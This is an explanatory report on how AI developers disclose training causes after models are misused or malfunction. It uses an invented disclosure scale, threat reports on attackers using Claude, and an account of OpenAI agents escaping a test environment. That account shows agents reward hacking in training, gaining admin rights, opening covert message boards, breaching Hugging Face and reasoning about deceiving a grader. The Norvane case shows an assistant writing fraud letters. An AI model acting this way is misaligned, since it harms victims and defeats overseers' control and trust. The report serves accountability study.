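# Whether AI developers explain how a misused model was trained

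## Misuse, malfunction and what a developer could disclose

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images or fixing code. The company that trains a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, is its developer. The company or person that offers the model to users is its deployer, which is often also the developer. Some people use these models to commit fraud, write malicious software or make sexual images of people without their consent. When such a case becomes public, reporters often ask the developer how it trained the model.

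A reporter who asks how a misused model was trained may want to know whether it learned from dangerous material, or whether its trainers taught it to refuse such requests and, if they did, why it complied this time. Some reporters are really asking about a filter that should have caught the exchange, or about the account holder, and those matters have little to do with training. A developer can answer one of these questions truthfully without answering the others. To tell which one it has answered, a reader needs a rough idea of how a company makes a model.

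### Where a developer makes choices

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. In the first, developers collect text, images and other material, clean it and decide what to leave out. They can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. This choice seems to matter a good deal for sexual images of real people. The survey lists filtering sexual content from training data as an emerging and effective way to make such images harder to produce.

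The developer then pretrains the model, which learns to predict huge quantities of this material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge, but the developer has not yet shaped how it should answer a user.

Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not, often using the judgements of human raters. Developers usually alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Refusal training is part of post-training and applies the same techniques to harmful requests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a model rewarded for refusing malicious users can end up refusing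 harmless ones as well. The developer therefore has to decide how much the model should refuse. After a misuse case, outsiders would probably like to hear about that decision most.

The finished model then goes into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the protections the company adds around its main model, Claude. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, each detect one kind of violation during a conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. It can also warn a user or close the account. Its investigators look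 for patterns across many accounts and publish some of their findings in threat reports, which are periodic accounts of misuse that a developer has detected and stopped.

Training here means the steps that determine a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It includes data selection, pretraining and post-training, including training the model to refuse requests. It excludes system prompts, filters, monitoring and account bans, which leave the weights unchanged. Ezell and colleagues draw a similar line between causes in data, feedback and learning methods and causes in the system prompt and surrounding code. When the cause of a model's behavior lies outside training, a reporter who asks only about training will miss it. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed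 this to a change in the system prompt.

Training is not always easy to separate from other safeguards. Some of Anthropic's classifiers are fine-tuned versions of Claude, so a developer may well train its filters too, though these are separate from the model that was misused. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so a question about how a model was trained needs to specify a version and a date. When Anthropic's detection work finds a problem, it can respond by updating the reward models it uses in training or by adjusting the system prompt, and "We have fixed the issue" could refer to either.

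### Misuse and malfunction

In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause or attempt harm. In a malfunction, a model acts harmfully without anyone asking it to, for example because training rewarded the wrong behaviour. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 safety survey similarly separates malicious use, which covers intentional harm, from malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters.

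Some real events involve both misuse and malfunction. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, includes both kinds, and its editors treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an event. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a deepfake used in a scam, which can be misuse even though the tool that made it worked as its designers intended.

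The following invented case is harder to classify as misuse or malfunction. A company called Norvane tests a new assistant, and the testers complain that it refuses too much. Norvane tells its human raters to give refusals low marks during post-training, and the raters also mark down some sensible refusals. Soon after release, a man asks the assistant to write letters in the name of a bank's fraud department and says plainly that he wants to trick elderly customers. The assistant writes forty letters, and eleven people send him money.

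This is misuse, because somebody asked for the harm. But the product complied too readily because of a decision in post-training, which is the kind of cause one expects behind a malfunction. To decide whether an AI system is implicated in an event, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause, and developers, deployers and users can all be responsible at once. The man's guilt therefore doesn't settle any question about the raters, although Norvane can truthfully talk about his guilt instead of discussing them.

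### The disclosure scale

Norvane's press office could reply in many ways. A scale from 0 to 5 ranks the replies by how far they go towards explaining the cause in training. No developer or regulator uses this scale. Norvane and all the statements in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | What the developer discloses | What Norvane might say (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or "no comment" | "We do not comment on individual cases." |
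| 1 | Acknowledgement | "We know that someone used our assistant in a fraud, and we take this seriously." |
| 2 | Who misused the model, and what the developer did about the account | "One man ran the fraud from a paid account. We closed it on 4 March and gave our records to the police." |
| 3 | Which safeguard failed | "The assistant should have refused. Our fraud filter missed the letters because it looked only for suspicious links." |
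| 4 | A general training cause | "Our recent post-training made the assistant more compliant than we intended." |
| 5 | A specific training choice, with evidence | "In January we told raters to mark down refusals. Refusals on our fraud test fell from 94% to 61%. We retrained without that instruction and they returned to 93%." |

A training explanation is a public statement that links the incident to a particular decision about data, rewards or post-training. Statements at level 4 are the lowest that qualify, and they do so only loosely. "The assistant should have refused" is a level 3 statement because it describes what failed without explaining why. It can be mistaken for a statement about training because refusals come from training.

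The difference between levels 4 and 5 is evidence. A company can name a training cause in good faith and be wrong, particularly if it changed several things at once. Norvane's retraining run gives some reason to believe that the instruction to raters was the cause. Outsiders would still have to trust Norvane's numbers unless someone independent could repeat the test.

An answer gets the highest level it reaches, even if it skips lower ones. For example, Norvane might explain its reward scheme in detail and never mention the account. A higher level isn't always more useful to the person asking. A victim who wants to know whether the man can still write letters is better off with a level 2 answer. Sometimes a developer can't give an answer at a particular level. If the man had downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can copy) and run it on his own computer, there would have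 been no account to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can also bypass the safeguards on such models.

### Four audiences

So far Norvane has been talking to the press. It could also talk to a regulator, to an outside investigator it trusts with confidential material, or to other developers, who may soon have the same man as a customer. Norvane could give the public a level 2 answer, which is all a newspaper reader would see, while giving the regulator a level 4 answer and the investigator the rating instructions and test results, which is level 5. It could warn other developers about the wording that got past its filter without mentioning the raters.

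For this reason, public silence doesn't show whether the developer told anyone privately. Some of these private channels exist in law or in practice. California's SB 53 directs reports of certain critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). After three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic announced that it planned to work on an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A score based on public statements is therefore a minimum, and how much more the developer disclosed privately, if anything, is usually unknown.

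There are reasons to keep some of this private. Public incident databases mostly lack sensitive records, such as the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, and Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need these records to find causes. Under their proposal, developers and deployers would keep activity logs and system documentation and share them with investigators on request, so the fullest account of an incident would reach only a few people.

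A report to an authority may not contain the training explanation that the public did not get either. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic and technology policy, has drafted a common form for AI incidents. The form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory. One mandatory field covers how the AI system relates to the incident, and the possible answers include "overreliance and intentional misuse". The two fields on whether the incident had to do with the training data or the model are optional, with room for a short reply. Norvane could tick the box for misuse, leave those two fields blank and still file a complete form. Perset and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that authorities may want extra guidelines for obtaining information about causes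 from those with privileged access.

### What counts as an incident

Whether anyone expects a report depends on what counts as an "incident", and the two main definitions differ. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. "Use" explicitly includes intentional misuse. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard" instead.

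The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also covers events in which AI systems "cause or nearly cause harm". The database counts an event as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. For example, it is a near harm if a bank employee steps in as the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because that safeguard is built into the system.

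The Norvane case is an incident under both definitions because eleven people lost money. If a bank clerk had stopped the first payment and the man had given up, it would still be an incident under the database's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's. If Norvane's own filter had blocked the letters, it would usually not be an incident under the database's definition, and it would be at most a hazard under the OECD's. The classification is less clear if Norvane's staff notice the man and close his account before he posts anything. Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. On that reading, the staff are part of the safeguard, and the event would probably not be an incident either. If so, much of what developers describe in their threat reports would not count as incidents, because those reports deal with misuse the developers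 caught.

Sidhu and colleagues observe that the choice of definition affects what organisations monitor, report and investigate, and that in regulation it also determines who has which obligations. The statutes use narrower terms of their own, some of which cover events before any harm occurs. If only realised harm triggers a report, Norvane can keep its instruction to raters private until someone loses money, and by then it has to consider victims and possibly lawsuits. Reporting a near miss would have exposed the same training decision earlier, when Norvane had less to lose by explaining it. Aviation and other high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses to learn from them, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

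Both vocabularies have a place for a training decision that has not hurt anyone yet. Perset and Aranda include a system's design and training among possible hazards, so the instruction to raters might qualify from the day Norvane issued it, and the OECD's form accepts hazards as well as incidents. The database's editors would file it as an "issue", a category that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain by comparison with computer security, where a vulnerability is a weakness and an exposure is the event that follows from it. But the database works from publicly documented allegations, so the editors would have nothing to file if Norvane told only a regulator about its raters.

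## What developers have said after their models were misused

Developers publish little about training even when nothing has gone wrong, so their silence after a misuse case is hard to interpret. If Norvane has never told anyone how it instructs its raters, its refusal to discuss this after the fraud may just be habit. What a developer says after an incident is easier to interpret when compared with what it usually publishes.

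### What developers publish when nothing has gone wrong

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored large AI developers on openness since 2023. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they had published specific information, such as the size of their training data. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model.) Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results.

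The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall is due to changes in the scoring. The researchers rewrote most of the questions, made several of them stricter and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies also stopped publishing information. In 2024 Meta got credit for describing the stages of its training, the objective of each stage and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. It published none of these for Llama 4, which the researchers scored in 2025.

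Companies have also become less willing to write reports about themselves. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, 30% of the companies the researchers approached in 2025 agreed to write one, down from 74% in 2024.

Developers disclose least about training data. The table gives the share of indicators that selected companies satisfied in each of four groups. "Data acquisition" covers where the data came from, and "data properties" covers its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine it. "Model mitigations" covers protections that a developer adds in post-training and measures against theft of the model. "Monitoring" covers what happens after release, including whether the company discloses misuse.

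| Developer | Data acquisition | Data properties | Model mitigations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 80% | 57% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 40% | 43% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 80% | 71% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 37% | 43% |

Wan and colleagues give no percentage score for training methods, a group of three indicators. They report that roughly half the companies disclose the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions, and that only IBM releases code others could use to train and run its model. Anthropic must have earned no points for methods, because it earned at most three points on the 34 indicators about how a company builds its model, and its 25% for data acquisition accounts for all three.

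Companies are more open about the protections themselves. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, list the protections they add in post-training. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of how well these work, and no company publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. So a reader can often learn that a developer trained its model to refuse certain requests, and sometimes how often it refuses. Developers usually don't disclose how they trained the model to do this or what they gave up in exchange. Norvane could score quite well on these measures without mentioning its instruction to raters.

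One monitoring indicator is whether the developer discloses misuse incidents involving its model. Wan and colleagues don't give each company's score on this indicator, but xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on monitoring as a whole, so none of them can have satisfied it. OpenAI did comparatively well on monitoring, but it now discloses less about how it enforces its rules. In 2024 the researchers had a long OpenAI description of how human reviewers and automated classifiers find abuse and what happens to the accounts responsible. For o3, the model they scored in 2025, they found little more than a remark that it can refuse to make an image.

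These scores are an imperfect baseline. They describe flagship models as of May 2025, which the companies have since replaced. The researchers also had to compile the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and those companies scored about half as much on average as the ones that wrote their own. Some of that gap probably reflects information the six companies would have supplied if they had taken part. However, Anthropic did comment on its draft scores. Where it disclosed nothing, its standard reply was that the information is proprietary, and it gave this reply for 27 of the 100 indicators.

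IBM's score of 95 is the main evidence that developers could say more. IBM met every indicator on how it builds its model, so no general obstacle prevents a company from describing its training data. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what went into a model before they build on it, and its model cost an estimated $10 million. A company that has spent far more, and that competes for consumers who rarely ask about training data, has less reason to disclose as much.

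Most of the companies in the table would therefore break with their normal practice if they gave a level 5 answer after an incident. They would have to reveal the kind of detail they withhold about all their models, and do so for a model that had just embarrassed them. That doesn't excuse the silence, but it makes silence alone weak evidence of a particular mistake in training.

### How often developers respond to a reported incident

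The AI Incident Database gives a rough idea of how often anyone responsible replies. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports that contain a response, which they define as an official public reply from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. The reply should at least acknowledge the incident directly and without being prompted. It may also explain what happened, why, and what the responder is doing to prevent it from happening again. The editors hoped that such replies would supply the technical detail that news stories lack.

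Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, most of them news articles. They sorted all the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the developer and deployer were known. Then they read every report attached to the incidents with a tagged response, 638 in all, and compared those incidents with similar ones that had none.

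Since tagging began, 5.8% of new incidents have had a report tagged as a response. Across the whole database, the editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. These figures overstate the number of responses, because about 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the editors' own definition. Many recorded what victims, parents or legislators had said, and others quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had approached. Richards and colleagues found only five official replies that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative.

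The paper counts those five out of 64 reports in one passage, without explaining that figure, and out of 163 in a later one. The second total is probably right, because five out of 163 is 3%, which fits the finding that 97% failed the definition, while five out of 64 is nearly 8%. Five replies can cover at most five of the 962 incidents, or about one in 200.

The official replies that Richards and colleagues describe explained little. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch in 2016, a Microsoft vice-president published a blog post about learning from the episode. A company whose security robot had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre issued an incident report. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images and said it was working on a fix. In each case the company promised to improve,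 but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the replies about what it had learned or what it would do differently. By their account, the replies belong near level 1 of the disclosure scale. None of the three incidents is a clear case of misuse, although some users did set out to provoke Tay.

When a journalist or regulator asked for comment, companies often blamed somebody else. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had assured it that people wrote them. A company whose software predicts sepsis in hospital patients responded to reports of high error rates by pointing out that hospitals could adjust the software themselves. Shifting blame is especially easy after misuse because there is always a user to blame, as in the Norvane case.

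A response was no more likely when it was clear whom to ask. The same company had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Where another business had built a product on a large technology company's language model, Richards and colleagues found no response from the technology company. The identity of the victim may also matter. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, but it responded to the users who encountered Tay with a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on a handful of cases.

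In many misuse cases, nobody knows which developer to ask about training. Neither the developer nor the deployer is known in 9.4% of the incidents, and about 80% of those involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. In 2023, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among the students. The database's 21 tagged responses to this incident cover the parents, the school, the police and the politicians, and the case helped to prompt new bills in the state and in Congress. The police never recovered the images, and no developer answered because nobody had established which tool the students used.

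These figures can't be treated as a general response rate for AI developers. The database depends on media reports, almost always in English, and journalists favour surprising or controversial events. A few prolific contributors decide much of what gets in, and a company's statement on its own website counts only if somebody submits it. The incidents also range from Tesla crashes to police software, so the 5.8% is not specific to misuse or to language models. The study does show that an invitation to explain failures voluntarily brought in almost nothing, and none of the responses appeared to come directly from a developer or deployer.

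The data also end in March 2025, before developers published most of their voluntary threat reports, which can describe misuse that no journalist had heard of.

### What Anthropic's threat reports contain

Anthropic issued three threat reports in 2025, in March, August and November. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which the attackers used AI to carry out much of the work autonomously. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people it has seen abusing AI.

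The latest report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they don't show how often people misuse Claude or how often Claude refuses.

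In one cyber case, a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. Another case, GTG-50014, involves suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. In one theft, they reached the data of about 200 companies through a single software supplier, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A third group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations and continuously searched for unknown flaws in security products.

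Anthropic describes these people in detail, including some of their aliases, the subjects the two students were studying, and the sums one group hoped to extort. It also publishes "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. It says that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. For the ShinyHunters affiliates, it adds that it banned accounts and introduced measures to detect later misuse. For GTG-10007, it mentions bans and additional monitoring.

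That is a thorough level 2 answer. Anthropic doesn't say in its accounts of these three operations why Claude carried out the work, whether it refused any of it, or whether a training decision made it more willing. The answer doesn't reach level 3 either, because Anthropic doesn't identify a particular safeguard that should have stopped the activity. "Strengthened our safeguards" could include retraining, but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic retrained anything here.

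Anthropic says that the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but it doesn't specify which versions they used in these operations. Each name refers to a family of models with several versions, so readers can't tell which of Anthropic's published safety tests apply to the model in a given case.

Anthropic came closer to addressing the question when it said that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This suggests that the company could have made its other models less useful to attackers but had not done so to the same degree. A reporter could reasonably ask why. But the remark doesn't make clear whether the safeguards on Mythos are part of its training or filters around it. The absence of known misuse might also have other causes, such as who had access to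 the newer models and for how long.

In some cases, how the attackers got access matters more than anything in the model's training. Several groups used API keys, the passwords software uses to connect to a model, stolen from Anthropic's customers. One politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European parties and media. This traffic would at first have looked to Anthropic like a customer's. Explaining how the keys leaked would probably help those victims more than describing Claude's post-training, although it wouldn't explain why Claude complied once the hacker had connected.

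In another case, Claude was hardly involved. GTG-50021 sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. No decision in Claude's training could have contributed to that fraud. A threat report may therefore name a model that didn't cause the harm.

### Whether threat reports can be trusted

Critics complain that outsiders cannot verify threat reports and that the reports serve as publicity for the companies that write them. The first complaint is partly right. Other security teams can check the indicators of compromise against their own records, and in July 2026 Microsoft published an account of a method of theft and malware delivery that GTG-20006 used. Both help to confirm that the attacks took place. Claude's contribution is harder to confirm, because the evidence for it consists of conversations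 and account records that Anthropic holds. Most of the victims are anonymous, so journalists cannot easily ask them.

Anthropic's broader conclusions are even harder to test. The company tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth. It concludes that several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. That may well be true, but nobody can observe the same attackers working without Claude, and the conclusion depends on the judgement of Anthropic, which sells the model.

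Describing how Claude ran much of an espionage operation also advertises what Claude can do. Anthropic says that its newest models were almost entirely uninvolved, and it advises readers to buy AI access only through authorised channels. Both statements can be true and still help its business. Anthropic also stresses more than once that the attackers stole keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

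However, a company that only wanted flattering coverage could have left out a great deal. Anthropic volunteered that criminals and a suspected state espionage group had used Claude against governments, an airline and a charity, in cases that might otherwise never have been linked to Claude. A desire for publicity could explain why Anthropic picked the most striking cases and how it framed them, but it doesn't explain well why the company published them at all, since saying nothing would have been easier and, judging by the incident database, normal.

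Anthropic says it discloses malicious use of its services because it has a responsibility to do so. It hopes the findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns, give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats, and strengthen collective defences. The contents suit these aims fairly well. A security team that wants to block an attacker needs internet addresses and a description of the attacker's habits, but doesn't need to know how Anthropic rewards refusals during training.

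But the same aims would also justify saying more about training. If a particular way of rewarding a model had made it more helpful to criminals, other developers would want to know before using it themselves, and a government trying to understand new threats presumably would too. Anthropic may not have found any such cause, or it may have told its partners privately, but its public statements about these operations don't show which.

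The table sets out the main cases. "Nothing" in the last column refers to the developer's public account of that case.

| Case | Date | Who made it public | Level reached | What the developer said about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images at Westfield High School | 2023 | Parents and the school, then the press | None possible, developer unknown | No developer to ask |
| GTG-20006, espionage against Ukrainian and other targets | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026, published September 2026 | Anthropic; Microsoft had described one of the methods in July 2026 | 2 | Nothing; general mention of stronger safeguards |
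| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Same period | Anthropic | 2 | Nothing; account bans and new detection measures |
| GTG-10007, search for software flaws and intrusions | Same period | Anthropic | 2 | Nothing; account bans and additional monitoring |

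## When developers do explain training

Anthropic's threat reports don't cover training, but developers do sometimes explain publicly how they trained a model that caused trouble, and OpenAI has done so at length. The fullest explanations concern malfunctions, which are not misuse because nobody set out to cause harm with the models. These cases can't show that a developer would say as much after a criminal had used its model, but they do show what a real training explanation looks like, how a company arrives at one and how much it can still leave out.

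### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

OpenAI had asked the models to hack only practice targets, in a test called ExploitGym, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had tricked them, so the incident was a malfunction.

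Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence that its own models were involved only on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July and soon promised a technical report. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that he had asked OpenAI's executives to release the details for others in the industry to study, as ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after it had admitted its part.

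### What OpenAI said about training

Much of OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers computer security, but one part discusses why the two models involved behaved as they did. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents, which are running copies of a model that can use tools and act on their own.

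OpenAI's explanation starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns its training or test reward in a way its trainers did not intend. If the grader in reinforcement learning checks only the result, a model that cheated gets the same reward as one that did the task properly.

OpenAI gives two examples from training. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent got into the place where the hidden copy was stored, pasted the original into its answer and received a positive reward. In another task, the agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent explored the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It again received a positive reward.

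The second task could not be completed as intended. OpenAI writes that it tries to repair such broken tasks but cannot catch them all at the scale on which it trains. It adds that it sometimes wants a model to find a hidden shortcut, so the line between wanted and unwanted shortcuts is hard to draw. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment increasingly often.

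OpenAI gives a similar explanation for cooperation between agents. It trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through a dedicated tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool left notes in shared storage, and other agents found them and began to reply. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from the legitimate training, in which cooperating had helped agents succeed. Over the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

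Some of this training also took place while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through an internal OpenAI service meant to supply them with software. Agents left the first message there in May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the messages, but within days agents had set up a new message board by other means. OpenAI notes that these agents came from the model it had trained during the earlier period.

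To find this, OpenAI searched records of millions of its models' past attempts at tasks, including their written reasoning, actions and final answers. It used automated monitors that it had adjusted after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A search like this can establish that a behaviour was present in training and became more common. But it works best when the model writes down what it is doing, and monitors adjusted to one incident will probably miss contributing causes that look different.

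Training only partly explains why things went so wrong in this test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. The test included impossible tasks, and the model attempting them had, by OpenAI's account, learned in training to keep trying and picked up some bad ways of doing so.

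In a companion post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to what the research model did in the test. The evidence supports about that much, because it consists of a rising trend in training followed by similar behaviour later. A stronger test would be to retrain the model with graders that caught the shortcuts and see whether the probing went away, as the invented company Norvane did with its instruction to raters. OpenAI reports no such experiment, which would probably be very expensive for a model of this size.

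Even so, OpenAI identifies particular kinds of reward, describes tasks in which it gave them and charts how the behaviour changed. This narrowly reaches level 5 on the disclosure scale. OpenAI also says it is changing training by expanding its use of graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward the model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. OpenAI is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it will set thresholds for intervening in a training run. It has given no results for these changes.

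### What OpenAI left out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report lacks the prompt (the instructions OpenAI gave the agents at the start). OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. She also found the report much less technical than the post-mortem (an account of a failure, its causes and the planned fixes) that Hugging Face published in July. Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text.

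If OpenAI had told the agents to succeed by any means, the prompt could account for much of what looks like a trained habit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not quote the instructions but reports that they made clear that an agent should use only one specified weakness in the target and would fail if it used another approach. This makes the prompt a less likely cause and OpenAI's training explanation somewhat more plausible.

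Commentators also complained that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which is the main evidence for OpenAI's claims about training. The companion post does contain extracts. For example, the agent that copied the hidden library wondered whether this was allowed and then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." Readers can judge such extracts for themselves, but they can't tell how typical they are of millions of attempts.

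OpenAI has also disclosed more about the model it withdrew than about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Its charts of behaviour during training come from runs that contributed to the withdrawn research model, and it provides none for Sol. METR estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but customers use it, so they would presumably like to know whether its training rewarded the same shortcuts. OpenAI instead stresses that its commercial products have protections the test lacked. In its own experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This finding is useful, but it concerns the protections around the model and provides little information about the effects of training.

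OpenAI has explained least about its staff's decisions. As Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in May, and on 27 June on-call staff decided to let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI writes in the companion post that some early signals "should have" triggered a response sooner, but in the technical report it writes "could have". The research model's training began during May and June, so fixing the environment when the team first noticed the problem might have kept some of this behaviour out of the model. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled these signals.

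### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the models' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. By their count, roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

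OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained the research model, citing intellectual property. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Its investigation therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the training explanation, which is based only on OpenAI's own account.

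METR reached a different view from OpenAI of the agents' motive, meaning the goal that appears in their written reasoning. In the technical report, OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answer to any task. They kept going because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and assumed that the grader would check how they had obtained the answer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's companion post is closer to METR's account and says that most agents already had the correct answer and were reasoning about the grader.

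The two motives suggest different problems in training. If the models broke in to steal answers, OpenAI could penalise looking up answers. If they already had the answers and were trying to satisfy an imagined grader, training may have taught them to think about graders more than about the task. OpenAI now plans to use graders that check how a model did its work. These agents believed they were already facing that kind of check, and they responded by researching ways to fake the record. The plan may still succeed, because the new graders will also reward a model for stopping. But it depends on a diagnosis that OpenAI described in two different ways on the same day.

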